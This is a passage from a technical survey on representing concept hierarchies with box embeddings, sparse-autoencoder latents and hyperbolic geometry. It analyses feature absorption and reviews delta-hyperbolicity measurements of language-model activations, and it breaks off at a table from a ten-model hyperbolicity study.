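Vilnis and colleagues addressed the problem of disjoint concepts by closing off the regions. Each concept is a box inside the unit cube, stored as a lower and an upper corner. The box's volume is the concept's probability, and the volume that two boxes share is the probability that both apply, so that

$$P(a \mid b) = \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(a \cap b)}{\mathrm{Vol}(b)} .$$

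In one dimension, boxes are intervals. Let animal be $[0, 0.6]$, dog $[0.1, 0.2]$ and pet $[0.15, 0.5]$. Dog lies inside animal, so $P(\text{animal} \mid \text{dog}) = 1$, while $P(\text{dog} \mid \text{animal}) = 0.1/0.6$, or about 0.17. Pet covers half of dog, so $P(\text{pet} \mid \text{dog}) = 0.5$. Plant can be $[0.7, 0.9]$, which does not overlap the other three.

"Pet dog" is the overlap $[0.15, 0.2]$, which lies inside both pet and dog, so we don't have to choose one of them as its parent. In any dimension, the overlap of two boxes is either another box or empty. *Geometric Relational Embeddings* (Xiong, 2024) shows this with a small family ontology in which the learned box for father matches the overlap of parent and male. Two balls that partly overlap share a lens-shaped region, which is not a ball.

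Boxes can't represent every pattern of overlap, though. Some flying animals are aquatic (ducks), some are mammals (bats), and some mammals are aquatic (whales), but no mammal both flies and lives in water. If each pair of three boxes overlaps, all three must share some space, because in each dimension three intervals that overlap in pairs have a common point. Training can make the shared space small but not empty. Vilnis and colleagues also mention that the space outside a box is not a box, so "not a dog" has no box of its own.

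The smallest box around two concepts acts as their nearest common ancestor, and it can include things that belong to neither. Suppose bird is $[0, 0.3]$, mammal is $[0.35, 0.45]$ and fish is $[0.5, 1]$. The smallest interval containing bird and fish is $[0, 1]$, which we can call vertebrate. Mammal lies inside it but overlaps neither bird nor fish. Writing $\wedge$ for overlap and $\vee$ for the smallest enclosing box, we have

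$$\text{mammal} \wedge (\text{bird} \vee \text{fish}) = \text{mammal}, \qquad (\text{mammal} \wedge \text{bird}) \vee (\text{mammal} \wedge \text{fish}) = \varnothing .$$

Mathematicians call an ordered structure with these two operations a lattice, and a lattice in which the two sides can differ is non-distributive. (The example Vilnis and colleagues give doesn't work, since both sides equal $[0.2, 0.3]$, but their claim is correct.) Order embeddings form a distributive lattice, so boxes are strictly more general. The extra generality suits a taxonomy, where a category that covers birds and fish usually covers other things too.

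On the WordNet test that Vendrov and colleagues introduced, boxes reached 92.2% accuracy and the probabilistic order embedding, with the same number of parameters, reached 91.7%. Being able to separate concepts therefore made little difference to yes-or-no questions about hypernymy, but it helped more with graded probabilities. When Vilnis and colleagues compared predicted conditional probabilities with the true ones on a large set of image captions, the error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.020 for boxes and 0.031 for the order embedding.

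Xiong's thesis applied a stricter test to three biomedical ontologies, counting a prediction as correct only if the child's box lay entirely inside the parent's. Boxes passed for 49%, 79% and 45% of test pairs, compared with 42%, 48% and 22% for the better of two ball-based methods. However, when each method listed the ten most likely parents of a concept in the Gene Ontology, the list included the right one only 3% of the time for boxes, compared with 10% for balls. One possible reason is that every box containing the child gets the same perfect score, so a distant ancestor ranks as high as the parent.

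### Why boxes are hard to train

Suppose training starts with animal at $[0, 0.6]$ and dog at $[0.7, 0.8]$. Dog should be inside animal, but their overlap is zero and stays zero if either moves slightly. Gradient descent relies on the effect of small changes, so it can't tell which way to move them. It also has trouble separating regions that start out nested. If plant starts at $[0.2, 0.3]$, inside animal, sliding it a little leaves the overlap at 0.1. The only small changes that reduce the overlap make plant narrower, but plant needs to move out of animal.

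Vilnis and colleagues dealt with disjoint boxes by switching to a substitute objective that pulls them together. Li, Vilnis and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothing the Geometry of Probabilistic Box Embeddings*, blurred the edges instead, which helped most when many boxes should be nearly disjoint. Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings*, went further by treating each edge as a random variable with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with one long tail. They chose it because the larger or smaller of two such variables has the same kind of distribution, so the overlap of two soft boxes is again a soft box. If $x$ is the distance between the typical positions of the overlap's lower and upper edges, negative when there is a gap, its expected length is approximately

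$$m(x) \approx \beta \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,x/\beta - 2\gamma}\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ sets the amount of blur and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.2 gives a length of 0.004 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.011. Closing the gap now increases the overlap, so training can move the boxes together. Dasgupta and colleagues also blurred the calculation of the overlap's edges, so that all four edges of the two intervals affect the result, including when one lies inside the other.

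Training can fail to find a good arrangement of boxes even when an exact one exists. Any tree fits exactly into nested intervals on a line, which are one-dimensional boxes. In experiments that trained such boxes on WordNet's mammals, the earlier smoothed boxes had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.85 and Gumbel boxes reached 0.93 (the score is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second). On a random tree with 3,000 nodes, with training on direct links and testing on indirect ones, the scores were 0.015 and 0.058. Gumbel boxes did better on both trees, but on the random tree both methods remained very far from the exact solution.

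Gumbel boxes trained only on direct links, with a penalty on oversized boxes, reached an F1 score of 62.6% on the full WordNet noun hierarchy. Dasgupta and colleagues list 43.0% for order embeddings and 32.2% for hyperbolic cones. Those two figures match the first column of the table above, where the cones do worst, so they don't show that boxes would still score higher if training included some indirect links.

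Boxes also cause a problem in high dimensions. A box's volume is the product of its side lengths, and Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that this product shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added. In 2,048 dimensions, a box with sides of 0.9 has a volume of about $10^{-94}$, too small for single-precision arithmetic. *TaxoBell* (2026) turns each box into a Gaussian with the same centre and a spread set by the box's widths. The logarithm of the volume is then a sum instead of a product, and containment becomes a matter of degree. A dictionary could also keep its boxes in a few dozen dimensions and leave the atoms in the full activation space.

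### Half-spaces in a sparse autoencoder

An SAE already gives each latent a firing region, which is a half-space for a ReLU latent. Hindupur and colleagues show that the region is also a half-space in a JumpReLU SAE, whose latents fire only above a learned threshold. In a top-k SAE, whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents' activations, and its region is a union of pyramid-like pieces.

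One half-space can contain another only if their boundaries are parallel. Suppose the dog latent fires where $w \cdot x > s$ and the animal latent where $v \cdot x > t$. If $w$ and $v$ point in different directions, some movement through activation space raises the dog score while lowering the animal score. Moving far enough in that direction from any point in the dog region switches off the animal latent while the dog latent still fires. If $w$ and $v$ point in the same direction, "dog" is just a stronger reading of "animal". Cat would need that direction too, so either every dog would be a cat or every cat a dog.

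Ordinary latents can still nest on the activations a model produces, but this nesting can fail when researchers edit activations to test a feature. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $u$ represents "animal" and $v$ represents what separates dogs from other animals, and suppose that $v$ never appears in an activation without $u$. Two latents that compute the dot products with $u$ and $v$ then nest perfectly on the data. But if a researcher subtracts $3u$ from the dog activation $3u + 2v$ to see what the model does without "animal", the remaining $2v$ still activates the dog latent but not the animal latent.

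Intersections can place one latent's region inside another's. If the dog latent can fire only where both its own score and the animal score are positive, its region lies entirely inside the animal latent's region. The parent gate in a Tree SAE has this effect. Sibling regions can also be disjoint. If $q$ is a third score, the mammal latent could require a positive animal score and $q > 1$, while the bird latent requires a positive animal score and $q < -1$. A pet-dog latent would need positive scores for both pet and dog. These rules don't change the decoder, which can still add atoms as vectors.

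Order embeddings and boxes are special cases of regions formed by intersecting half-spaces. In $n$ dimensions, the corner region of an order embedding is an intersection of $n$ half-spaces and a box is an intersection of $2n$, each with a boundary perpendicular to a coordinate axis. Concepts in a language model seldom line up with single coordinates of its activations, so a region-based encoder would first have to learn suitable directions, as an SAE's encoder does.

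The order-embedding penalty could also apply directly to latents, since they are non-negative. In the earlier corgi example, let the latents for a generic dog be $(3, 0)$. Encoding a corgi as dog plus a refinement, $(3, 2)$, gives a penalty of 0 for "a corgi is a dog". Encoding it with the whole-corgi atom alone, $(0, 3.6)$, gives a penalty of 9. Absorption therefore violates the coordinate order, and training could penalize it without changing how atoms combine. But someone would have to supply pairs such as corgi and dog, which is easy for WordNet and hard for a dictionary of unnamed latents.

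Fitting boxes to a finished SAE would avoid the need for labels. One could count how often the animal latent fires when the dog latent does, and treat that frequency as $P(\text{animal} \mid \text{dog})$. The counts would also identify pairs of latents that rarely fire together, which could serve as negative examples. Xiong's thesis found that boxes overlapped heavily when training included no negative examples. Like a hyperbolic layout fitted to joint firing, the boxes would reproduce any absorption in the SAE. The case for region-based dictionaries still rests mostly on analogy, because none of the order, cone and box methods described here learns its concepts by reconstructing a language model's activations.

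### Concepts as intersections of attributes

The most direct evidence from language models comes from *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026). Xiong defines "bird of prey" by attributes such as "can fly" and "can hunt", rather than giving it a direction of its own. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, which together define a half-space, and a concept is the intersection of the half-spaces for its attributes. Adding an attribute can only shrink this region, so the region for a more specific concept lies inside the region for a more general one.

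The idea comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of objects and their attributes. Each concept pairs a set of objects with all the attributes they share, and these pairs always form a lattice. Xiong's existence theorem applies this standard result to a table derived from embeddings. The theorem would also hold for a random table, so the evidence about language models has to come from the experiments.

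Xiong took five parts of WordNet, the largest with 7,704 plants, and had GPT-4o choose the attributes and label every object. For each of three models, an object's vector was the last hidden state averaged over the tokens of its name and synonyms. Xiong fitted a direction for each attribute by linear discriminant analysis and set the threshold halfway between the averages for objects with and without the attribute. The resulting half-spaces recovered the labels with F1 scores of 70–83%, compared with 45–50% for random directions and 50–68% for a baseline built from average embeddings.

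To test hypernymy, Xiong summarized each concept $A$ by a profile $\pi_A$, which lists its projection onto every attribute direction, rescaled to length one. The degree to which $A$ is a kind of $B$ is

$$\text{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\;\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}, \qquad \phi(t) = \log(1 + e^t),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. The intention is that $A$ should score highly on the attributes that are prominent in $B$. The table shows F1 scores in per cent for predicting WordNet's hypernym relations, with the average-embedding baseline in brackets.

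| Domain | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 77.1 (66.7) | 75.1 (63.4) | 72.1 (64.9) |
| Plants | 70.4 (63.8) | 71.4 (60.9) | 57.1 (60.5) |
| Food | 75.4 (55.7) | 75.6 (50.6) | 62.0 (54.8) |
| Events | 68.3 (59.1) | 65.6 (55.6) | 61.8 (55.0) |
| Cognition | 69.6 (56.8) | 66.4 (53.4) | 61.1 (52.6) |

The attribute profiles beat the baseline in 14 of 15 comparisons, often by more than ten points. Ordinary linear directions evidently contain much information about hypernymy, if one knows which attributes to look for.

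It is less clear whether the score measures containment. With 100 attributes and a profile of length one, a typical entry is about 0.1 in size, so every value of $\sigma$ is close to one half and every inclusion score, even a concept's score with itself, lies between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. For entries this small, the formula is close to a constant plus two terms, the sum of $A$'s profile and the dot product of the two profiles. The dot product is symmetric, so almost all of the score's asymmetry comes from the first term, which measures how strongly $A$ has attributes in general and barely depends on $B$. The score is much like a Poincaré embedding, where distance gives similarity and radius gives generality.

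The method for combining concepts has a similar problem. Xiong defines the overlap of two concepts as something that should have the attributes of both, but the formula takes the smaller of the two projections for each attribute, which keeps only what they share. The top results for the overlap of horse and zebra include pony, stallion and mare. No animal belongs to both species, so the overlap should be empty, but the results look more like terms closely related to "horse".

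The attribute result is more useful for dictionaries than the inclusion score. Latents for flying and hunting could serve as the half-spaces, and "bird of prey" would become a rule over existing latents rather than another atom. But the rule would miss every case that any of those latents misses. If three attribute latents each fire on 90% of the cases they should, and their misses are independent, their intersection covers only 73%. Absorption would make some of these misses systematic, since a flying latent that doesn't fire on eagles would make the rule exclude every eagle.

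## Whether geometry or the sparsity penalty causes the failures

Whether a new geometry would prevent absorption depends on what causes it. If the cause is that flat space misrepresents hierarchical concepts, curved space or nested boxes might help. If the cause is the pressure to use few latents, absorption should appear in any dictionary trained under the same pressure, whatever its geometry.

### Absorption with two perpendicular features

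Again let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $u$ represents animal and $v$ represents what separates dogs from other animals. Suppose 20% of activations are $u$, 10% are $u + v$, and the rest contain neither. Since $v$ never occurs without $u$, dog implies animal.

A dictionary with atoms $u$ and $v$ needs two latents for dogs and one for other animals, so it uses $0.1 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.4$ active latents on average. If we replace $v$ with $u + v$, as in the corgi example, the average falls to 0.3 and reconstruction is still perfect. An ordinary encoder can keep the animal latent off for dogs by giving it the direction $u - v$, whose dot product is 1 with $u$ and 0 with $u + v$.

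A ReLU SAE penalizes the sum of the latents instead of their number, and its atoms usually have length one. Reconstructing a dog with the rescaled atom $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ then requires a latent of 1.414, so the average penalty is 0.341, still below 0.4. No other encoding of a dog has a smaller penalty, because the latents on unit-length atoms must add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct.

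Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result for every degree of absorption. Their child atom is $v + \delta u$ and their parent latent reads the direction $u - \delta v$, with $\delta$ running from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is perfect throughout, and the average penalty is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability of parent and child together and $p_{10}$ the probability of the parent alone. With the numbers above, this falls steadily from 0.4 to 0.3. The proof lets the child atom grow longer as $\delta$ increases, which an SAE with unit-length atoms does not allow. Correcting for length gives $0.2 + 0.1\,(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2})$, which also falls steadily, from 0.4 to 0.341. Training therefore has an incentive to absorb from the first small step.

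This calculation involves no curvature. The features add as vectors, and the step from animal to dog is perpendicular to animal, as in Park and colleagues' theory. Absorption can therefore happen even if the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true.

Chanin and colleagues also tested this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one feature (the child) occur only alongside another (the parent), while keeping the child's overall frequency at 5%. The SAE absorbed the parent into the child but still recovered the other two features. The directions were perpendicular in both runs and only the pattern of co-occurrence differed, so geometry can't explain the change. A batch top-k SAE trained on a similar set of 12 features also showed absorption. This type of SAE has no sparsity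 penalty, but it limits how many latents can be active, and keeping the parent latent off allows another to be active.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a more general condition. In an optimal dictionary with a penalty on the size of its latents, no latent fires only while another is active. A hierarchy requires such latents, since a dog latent should fire only when an animal latent does. Mutually exclusive categories such as mammal and fish can satisfy Dorrell's conditions, which helps explain why a dictionary may keep them and lose the broader concept above them. Dorrell concludes that feature splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies. The analysis assumes an ideal encoder, but the real SAEs in the study satisfied the conditions on their training data and increasingly violated them on more distant data.

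The price of a latent can also eliminate the specific concepts instead of the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this case, in which a parent atom replaces its children. They give each child the vector $u + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are perpendicular to $u$ and to one another, and suppose that $k$ children occur in the same activation. Encoding the children separately costs $\lambda k$ at a price of $\lambda$ per active latent. Using only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

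$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

Trained top-k SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 synthetic settings. But the formula has limited relevance to taxonomies, because a token usually names one kind of animal, and with $k = 1$ the parent never gives a lower loss, whatever the sparsity penalty.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real SAEs with a first-letter spelling task, since the correct first letter of every token is known. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words and their first letters, followed by a new word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word and looked for the SAE latents that best matched each probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models, and had dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000 atoms. No SAE's latents identified first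 letters as well as the probes did.

The latent for words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A second latent fired instead. Its atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly and so supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the second latent to zero reduced the model's score for the letter S, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. Setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect once the S direction was removed from its atom, so the model was using the absorbed direction to spell the word.

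They measured absorption on the tokens that the probe classifies correctly. The absorption rate is the share of these tokens on which none of the main latents for the letter fires and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The rate rose with sparsity and with the width of the dictionary, as the derivation would suggest. A wider dictionary has more atoms for specific words. Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, including ones they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate is conservative because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the general latent still fires weakly.

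However, this metric can't detect failures caused by geometry, because it counts only tokens that the linear probe gets right. In every case it records, a single direction was enough to identify the letter. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that absorption can occur without curvature, but they don't cover concepts that a linear probe cannot find.

### What would remove the incentive

Suppose a hyperbolic dictionary has an atom at the point for dog. It can reconstruct a dog with that atom alone, which uses one latent, or by combining an animal atom with a refinement through Möbius addition, which uses two. The averages are again 0.3 and 0.4, because the number of latents used does not depend on how the atoms combine.

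Curvature does make some difference if training penalizes the size of the latents, measured as hyperbolic distance from the centre. If the animal atom and a perpendicular refinement each contribute a distance of 5, the penalty is 10 for using both and 9.3 for using a single dog atom. In flat space, the penalty for the single atom would be 7.1. Absorption still reduces the penalty in hyperbolic space, but by less, because the path through the parent is almost as short as the direct one.

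Boxes have a similar problem. If the dog box lies inside the animal box, every dog activates both latents. A penalty on each active latent then favors shrinking the animal box or moving the dog box out of it. A strict containment rule would prevent this, but training could still reduce the animal latent's contribution to almost nothing.

The incentive changes if a latent adds nothing to the penalty whenever one of its descendants is active. The table shows the average penalty for the two encodings, with and without this rule. The rows for total size use unit-length atoms in flat space.

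| Penalty | Separate animal and refinement atoms | Dog atom that includes animal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of active latents | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Total size of latents | 0.400 | 0.341 |
| Number of active latents, ancestors free | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Total size of latents, ancestors free | 0.300 | 0.341 |

When the penalty counts active latents, exempting ancestors only makes separate atoms and absorption tie, so another incentive is needed to keep the animal latent on, such as the coarse-to-fine losses in Matryoshka and Tree SAEs. When the penalty measures activation size, the exemption gives separate atoms a lower penalty than absorption, but a barely active dog latent would also exempt the animal latent on a picture of a cat. The tree-structured penalty of Jenatton and colleagues prevents this by penalizing whole branches. With Euclidean lengths and equal weights, that penalty is 0.441 for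 separate atoms and 0.483 for absorption.

All of these rules work with ordinary linear atoms, but they require knowing which atoms are ancestors of which. A region-based dictionary could have an advantage here, because these relationships would follow from which regions contain which, without a stored list of links. Even then, the change in the penalty would be what removed the incentive for the failures. A fair test of a new geometry would train flat and curved dictionaries on the same activations, each with and without exempting ancestors from the sparsity penalty.

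Work on vision models offers some support for changing the objective first. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) observe that latents for objects often fail to fire on some patches of an object they otherwise cover. They attribute this partly to a training objective that treats neighbouring patches as independent. They kept the linear atoms but changed the loss and the encoder to take neighbouring patches into account, and the new method recovered concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. The synthetic data had the kind of spatial structure that the method assumes, which weakens this evidence, but the latents also matched concepts better on a real vision model. The changes account for neighbouring patches rather than parent concepts, so the result applies to hierarchies only by analogy.

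### Concepts with the wrong shape for the encoder

Geometry can still cause failures of its own. Hindupur and colleagues show that every SAE encoder builds in assumptions about the shape of concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. A top-k encoder suits concepts that differ in direction and all vary along the same number of dimensions. An SAE tends to miss concepts that don't fit its assumptions, however well it is trained.

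This problem is separate from the sparsity penalty. On the two-dimensional cluster that no straight line could isolate, ReLU and JumpReLU latents did badly at every sparsity level tested, because their firing regions had the wrong shape.

Another experiment used five clusters in 128 dimensions, the simplest varying along 6 dimensions and the most complex along 126. A top-k SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster occupied. No single $k$ suits all five clusters. This could matter for hierarchies if a broad concept such as animal varies in more ways than a narrow one such as corgi.

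Hindupur and colleagues found related differences in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. SpaDE, their distance-based SAE, had latents that identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. This is reasonable evidence that the encoder's geometry matters beyond toy clusters, but it doesn't support using hyperbolic space, since SpaDE uses ordinary Euclidean distance. It is also unclear how often the categories in a taxonomy fail to be linearly separable. Hindupur and colleagues list hierarchical categories among the concepts that may not be, but in Park and colleagues' theory of the output layer, one direction separates animals from everything else.

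The arrangement of directions in flat space can also keep a latent from firing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) studies features that a model stores in opposite directions along the same line. If the encoder passes only positive scores, a latent that seems to have recovered one of these features can fail to fire when the feature occurs. This looks like absorption but requires no hierarchy, so a latent's failure to fire is not enough to identify the cause.

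### Dictionaries with too few atoms

A third cause is the reconstruction error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs with fewer latents than features to represent. When two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent's atom picks up part of the other feature, an effect the paper calls hedging.

The animal and dog example shows why. Suppose there is only one atom, which the encoder and decoder share, and tilt it from $u$ towards $v$ by an angle $\theta$. The average squared error is

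$$0.2 \sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The first term is the error on other animals and the second is the error on dogs. A pure animal atom has an error of 0.1. The best atom is tilted by 22.5 degrees and has an error of 0.059, so training produces a mixture of animal and dog rather than either concept alone. This calculation has no sparsity penalty. In their own version, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that the best atom lay between the two features both with and without a sparsity penalty.

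Hedging in Gemma-2-2B was measured by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the existing atoms moved along the new latents' directions compared with random directions. Hedging was much greater in dictionaries of 4,096 atoms or fewer, but some remained even with 65,536. In a separate case study, a single added latent came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. The existing atom whose component along the new direction shrank the most belonged to a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used in these and other links. This looks like a parent losing part of a child that had previously lacked its own atom.

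Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs face this trade-off because their first block is a narrow dictionary that has to reconstruct activations on its own. Their general atoms may therefore be less accurate than their low absorption scores suggest. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso got better results on several measures, including probing with a few latents, when they gave each block's loss about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger block's. A curved dictionary trained on squared error would face the same trade-off whenever it had fewer atoms than concepts.

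### When training finds neither the features nor their mergers

The derivation of absorption shows which dictionary has the lowest loss, but training may not find it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested whether training does, using synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. The experiment varied the sparsity penalty, the number of atoms, and the share of features in parent-child pairs, from none to all. Full recovery meant that every feature had its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95. A merger was an atom close to a combination of two features, which is what absorption should produce.

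Neither outcome occurred in 200 runs on part of the grid under the original protocol, or in 3,300 runs on the full grid with a more common optimizer. In the first set of runs, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. The typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest atom. Doubling the training time in the most promising of these settings made almost no difference.

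Nesting also had little effect. In the full grid, the best settings matched 4.6% of features when none were nested and 4.5% when all were. This comparison doesn't isolate hierarchy, because nesting also reduced each child feature's frequency from once in 32 samples to once in 1,024. But matching also failed without nesting, so absorption can't be the only cause of the failure.

The two sets of synthetic experiments contradict each other less than they appear to. Chanin and colleagues used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, so the features did not interfere with each other. Plascencia used 64 dimensions and four times as many features, with about eight active at once. Garg and colleagues' result implies that around 350 dimensions, up to a constant factor, would be enough for linear probes to read such features. With only 64, a one-layer encoder may have been unable to separate them.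 If so, the geometric problem is that too many directions are crowded into flat space, and adding a hierarchy would not help much. Plascencia points out that a method that organizes atoms into a tree can do little when most of the atoms don't match any feature.

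## How tree-like the distances inside language models are

Hyperbolic dictionaries would make most sense if a model's activations were already arranged like a tree. One way to check, using only distances and not concepts, is to test whether the distances between a set of activation vectors could be path lengths in some tree. The usual measure is delta-hyperbolicity ($\delta$), which is 0 when the distances fit a tree exactly and larger when they fit less well. Researchers have reported low values for language models, but $\delta$ is easy to misread, and one large set of published values can't be correct as printed.

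### The four-point rule

Take four points $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. There are three ways to split them into two pairs, and each gives a sum of two distances:

$$d(a,b) + d(c,d), \qquad d(a,c) + d(b,d), \qquad d(a,d) + d(b,c).$$

The $\delta$ of the four points is half the difference between the largest sum and the second largest.

In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. Suppose dog and cat are children of mammal, eagle and sparrow are children of bird, and mammal and bird are children of animal. Dog and cat are 2 steps apart, as are eagle and sparrow, and every other pair is 4 steps apart. The sums are 4, 8 and 8, so $\delta = 0$. Both larger sums include the path between mammal and bird twice, and the smallest doesn't include it.

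A star, in which four concepts share one parent, also has $\delta = 0$, because every distance is 2 and all three sums are 4. For a square with sides of length 1, two of the sums are 2 and the diagonals add up to $2\sqrt{2}$, or 2.83. This gives $\delta = 0.41$, so no tree has these distances.

For a larger set of points, researchers usually sample many groups of four, take the largest $\delta$ they find and divide it by the diameter, the greatest distance between any two points. The square's score is $0.41/1.41$, or 0.29. Some papers double $\delta$ before dividing, which would make the square's score 0.59. The scores below are not doubled unless marked.

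### Random vectors also score near zero

The four concepts in the star are equally far apart. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly equidistant, so they score close to 0 even though they contain no hierarchy.

Distances between independent Gaussian vectors vary because the vectors' lengths and the angles between them vary. Differences in length add about the same amount to all three sums used to compute $\delta$, so they mostly cancel and $\delta$ depends mainly on the angles. By a rough calculation, in 4,096 dimensions a typical group of four has a $\delta$ of about 0.5% of the distance between two points, and the largest among 1,000 groups is about 2%. These distances closely fit a star, a tree with no levels between the root and the leaves. Points on a straight line have a $\delta$ of exactly 0, since a line is a tree that never branches.

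A low score is therefore weak evidence of hierarchy unless it is clearly lower than the score for unstructured vectors with similar lengths and spread.

### Token embeddings

Yang and colleagues chose hyperbolic space for HypLoRA partly because of the $\delta$ they measured in token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. They calculated $\delta$ from the straight-line distances between the tokens in each prompt, using four sets of arithmetic problems. The average of $2\delta$ ranged from 0.06 for LLaMA3-8B to 0.12 for Gemma-7B. For comparison, they list 0 for a tree, 0.40 for a graph built from the PubMed database, 0.62 for a random graph and 0.99 for a sphere. They conclude that token embeddings have a strong tree-like structure.

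The list of reference values doesn't include random vectors. For these, doubling the estimate above gives about 0.04 in 4,096 dimensions, or about 0.09 if the vectors vary mainly along 1,000 of those dimensions. These figures are rough, because real embeddings differ more in length and prompts repeat tokens, but they are in the same range as the measured values. Much of the apparent tree structure could therefore come from high dimension alone.

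The value for the sphere also makes the embeddings look more tree-like than they are, because Yang and colleagues measured distances on the sphere along its surface but distances between embeddings in straight lines. Four points equally spaced around the equator have a doubled score of 1 when measured along the surface, but only 0.59 when measured in straight lines.

*Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability through Hyperbolic Geometry* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper by some of the same authors, gives another reason for caution. In it, points in a two-dimensional Poincaré ball have a doubled score of 0.14, higher than the average for any of the token embeddings. Taken at face value, these scores imply that ordinary embeddings are more hyperbolic than hyperbolic space, which would be strange. The result would make more sense if the embeddings' low scores partly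 reflect their thousands of dimensions, and if the ball's score depends on how widely the points are spread.

Yang and colleagues checked whether straight-line distances can reasonably stand in for distances in a graph. They embedded several graphs with a small neural network and found that graphs with a higher $\delta$ tended to give embeddings with a higher $\delta$. This supports using $\delta$ on embeddings, but it doesn't test whether embeddings without any tree structure would also have a low $\delta$.

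Their other evidence is that specific tokens tend to have longer embeddings than general ones, as in a hyperbolic layout. The table gives average lengths.

| Tokens | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words (to, in, that) | 0.951 | 1.027 | 0.353 | 3.160 |
| Question and quantity words (how, many, cost) | 1.222 | 1.429 | 0.456 | 3.561 |
| Category nouns (animal, fruit, color) | 1.325 | 1.494 | 0.499 | 3.765 |
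| Specific words (dog, apple, purple) | 1.364 | 1.501 | 0.569 | 3.998 |

The order is the same in all four models, but in each the largest increase in length is between function words and the next group, and "to" is not a broader concept than "dog". For a taxonomy, the relevant comparison is between the last two rows, category nouns and specific words. Length increases between them by 14% in LLaMA3-8B, 6% in Gemma-7B, 3% in LLaMA-7B and less than 1% in LLaMA-13B. But the category nouns also appeared two to three times as often as the specific words, and length falls with frequency throughout the vocabulary. Comparing general and specific words of equal frequency would separate the effect of generality from that of frequency. Yang and colleagues describe the link between frequency and length as a correlation, not a cause.

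The final layer looks less tree-like than the embeddings. In the workshop paper, average doubled scores at the final layer ranged from 0.23 to 0.34 across four models. Hard mathematics problems scored slightly higher than easy ones (0.26 against 0.23 in LLaMA3-8B), which the paper interprets as models losing the hierarchical structure of difficult problems. This difference between hard and easy problems is tentative, because the paper labelled only 61 problems as hard and did not control for their length.

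### An atlas of ten models

The largest study, *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), covers ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from four benchmarks: MATH500 (mathematics), HumanEval (programming), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For every prompt and layer, the researchers sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens and calculated $\delta$ divided by the diameter, without doubling. This produced 818,904 measurements, which is consistent with 2,748 prompts per model if every layer and the embeddings are included.

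The score changes with depth. The table gives median scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Base, where "middle" means the layers 35% to 70% of the way through the model.

| Prompts | Embedding | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| HumanEval | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| WinoGrande | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

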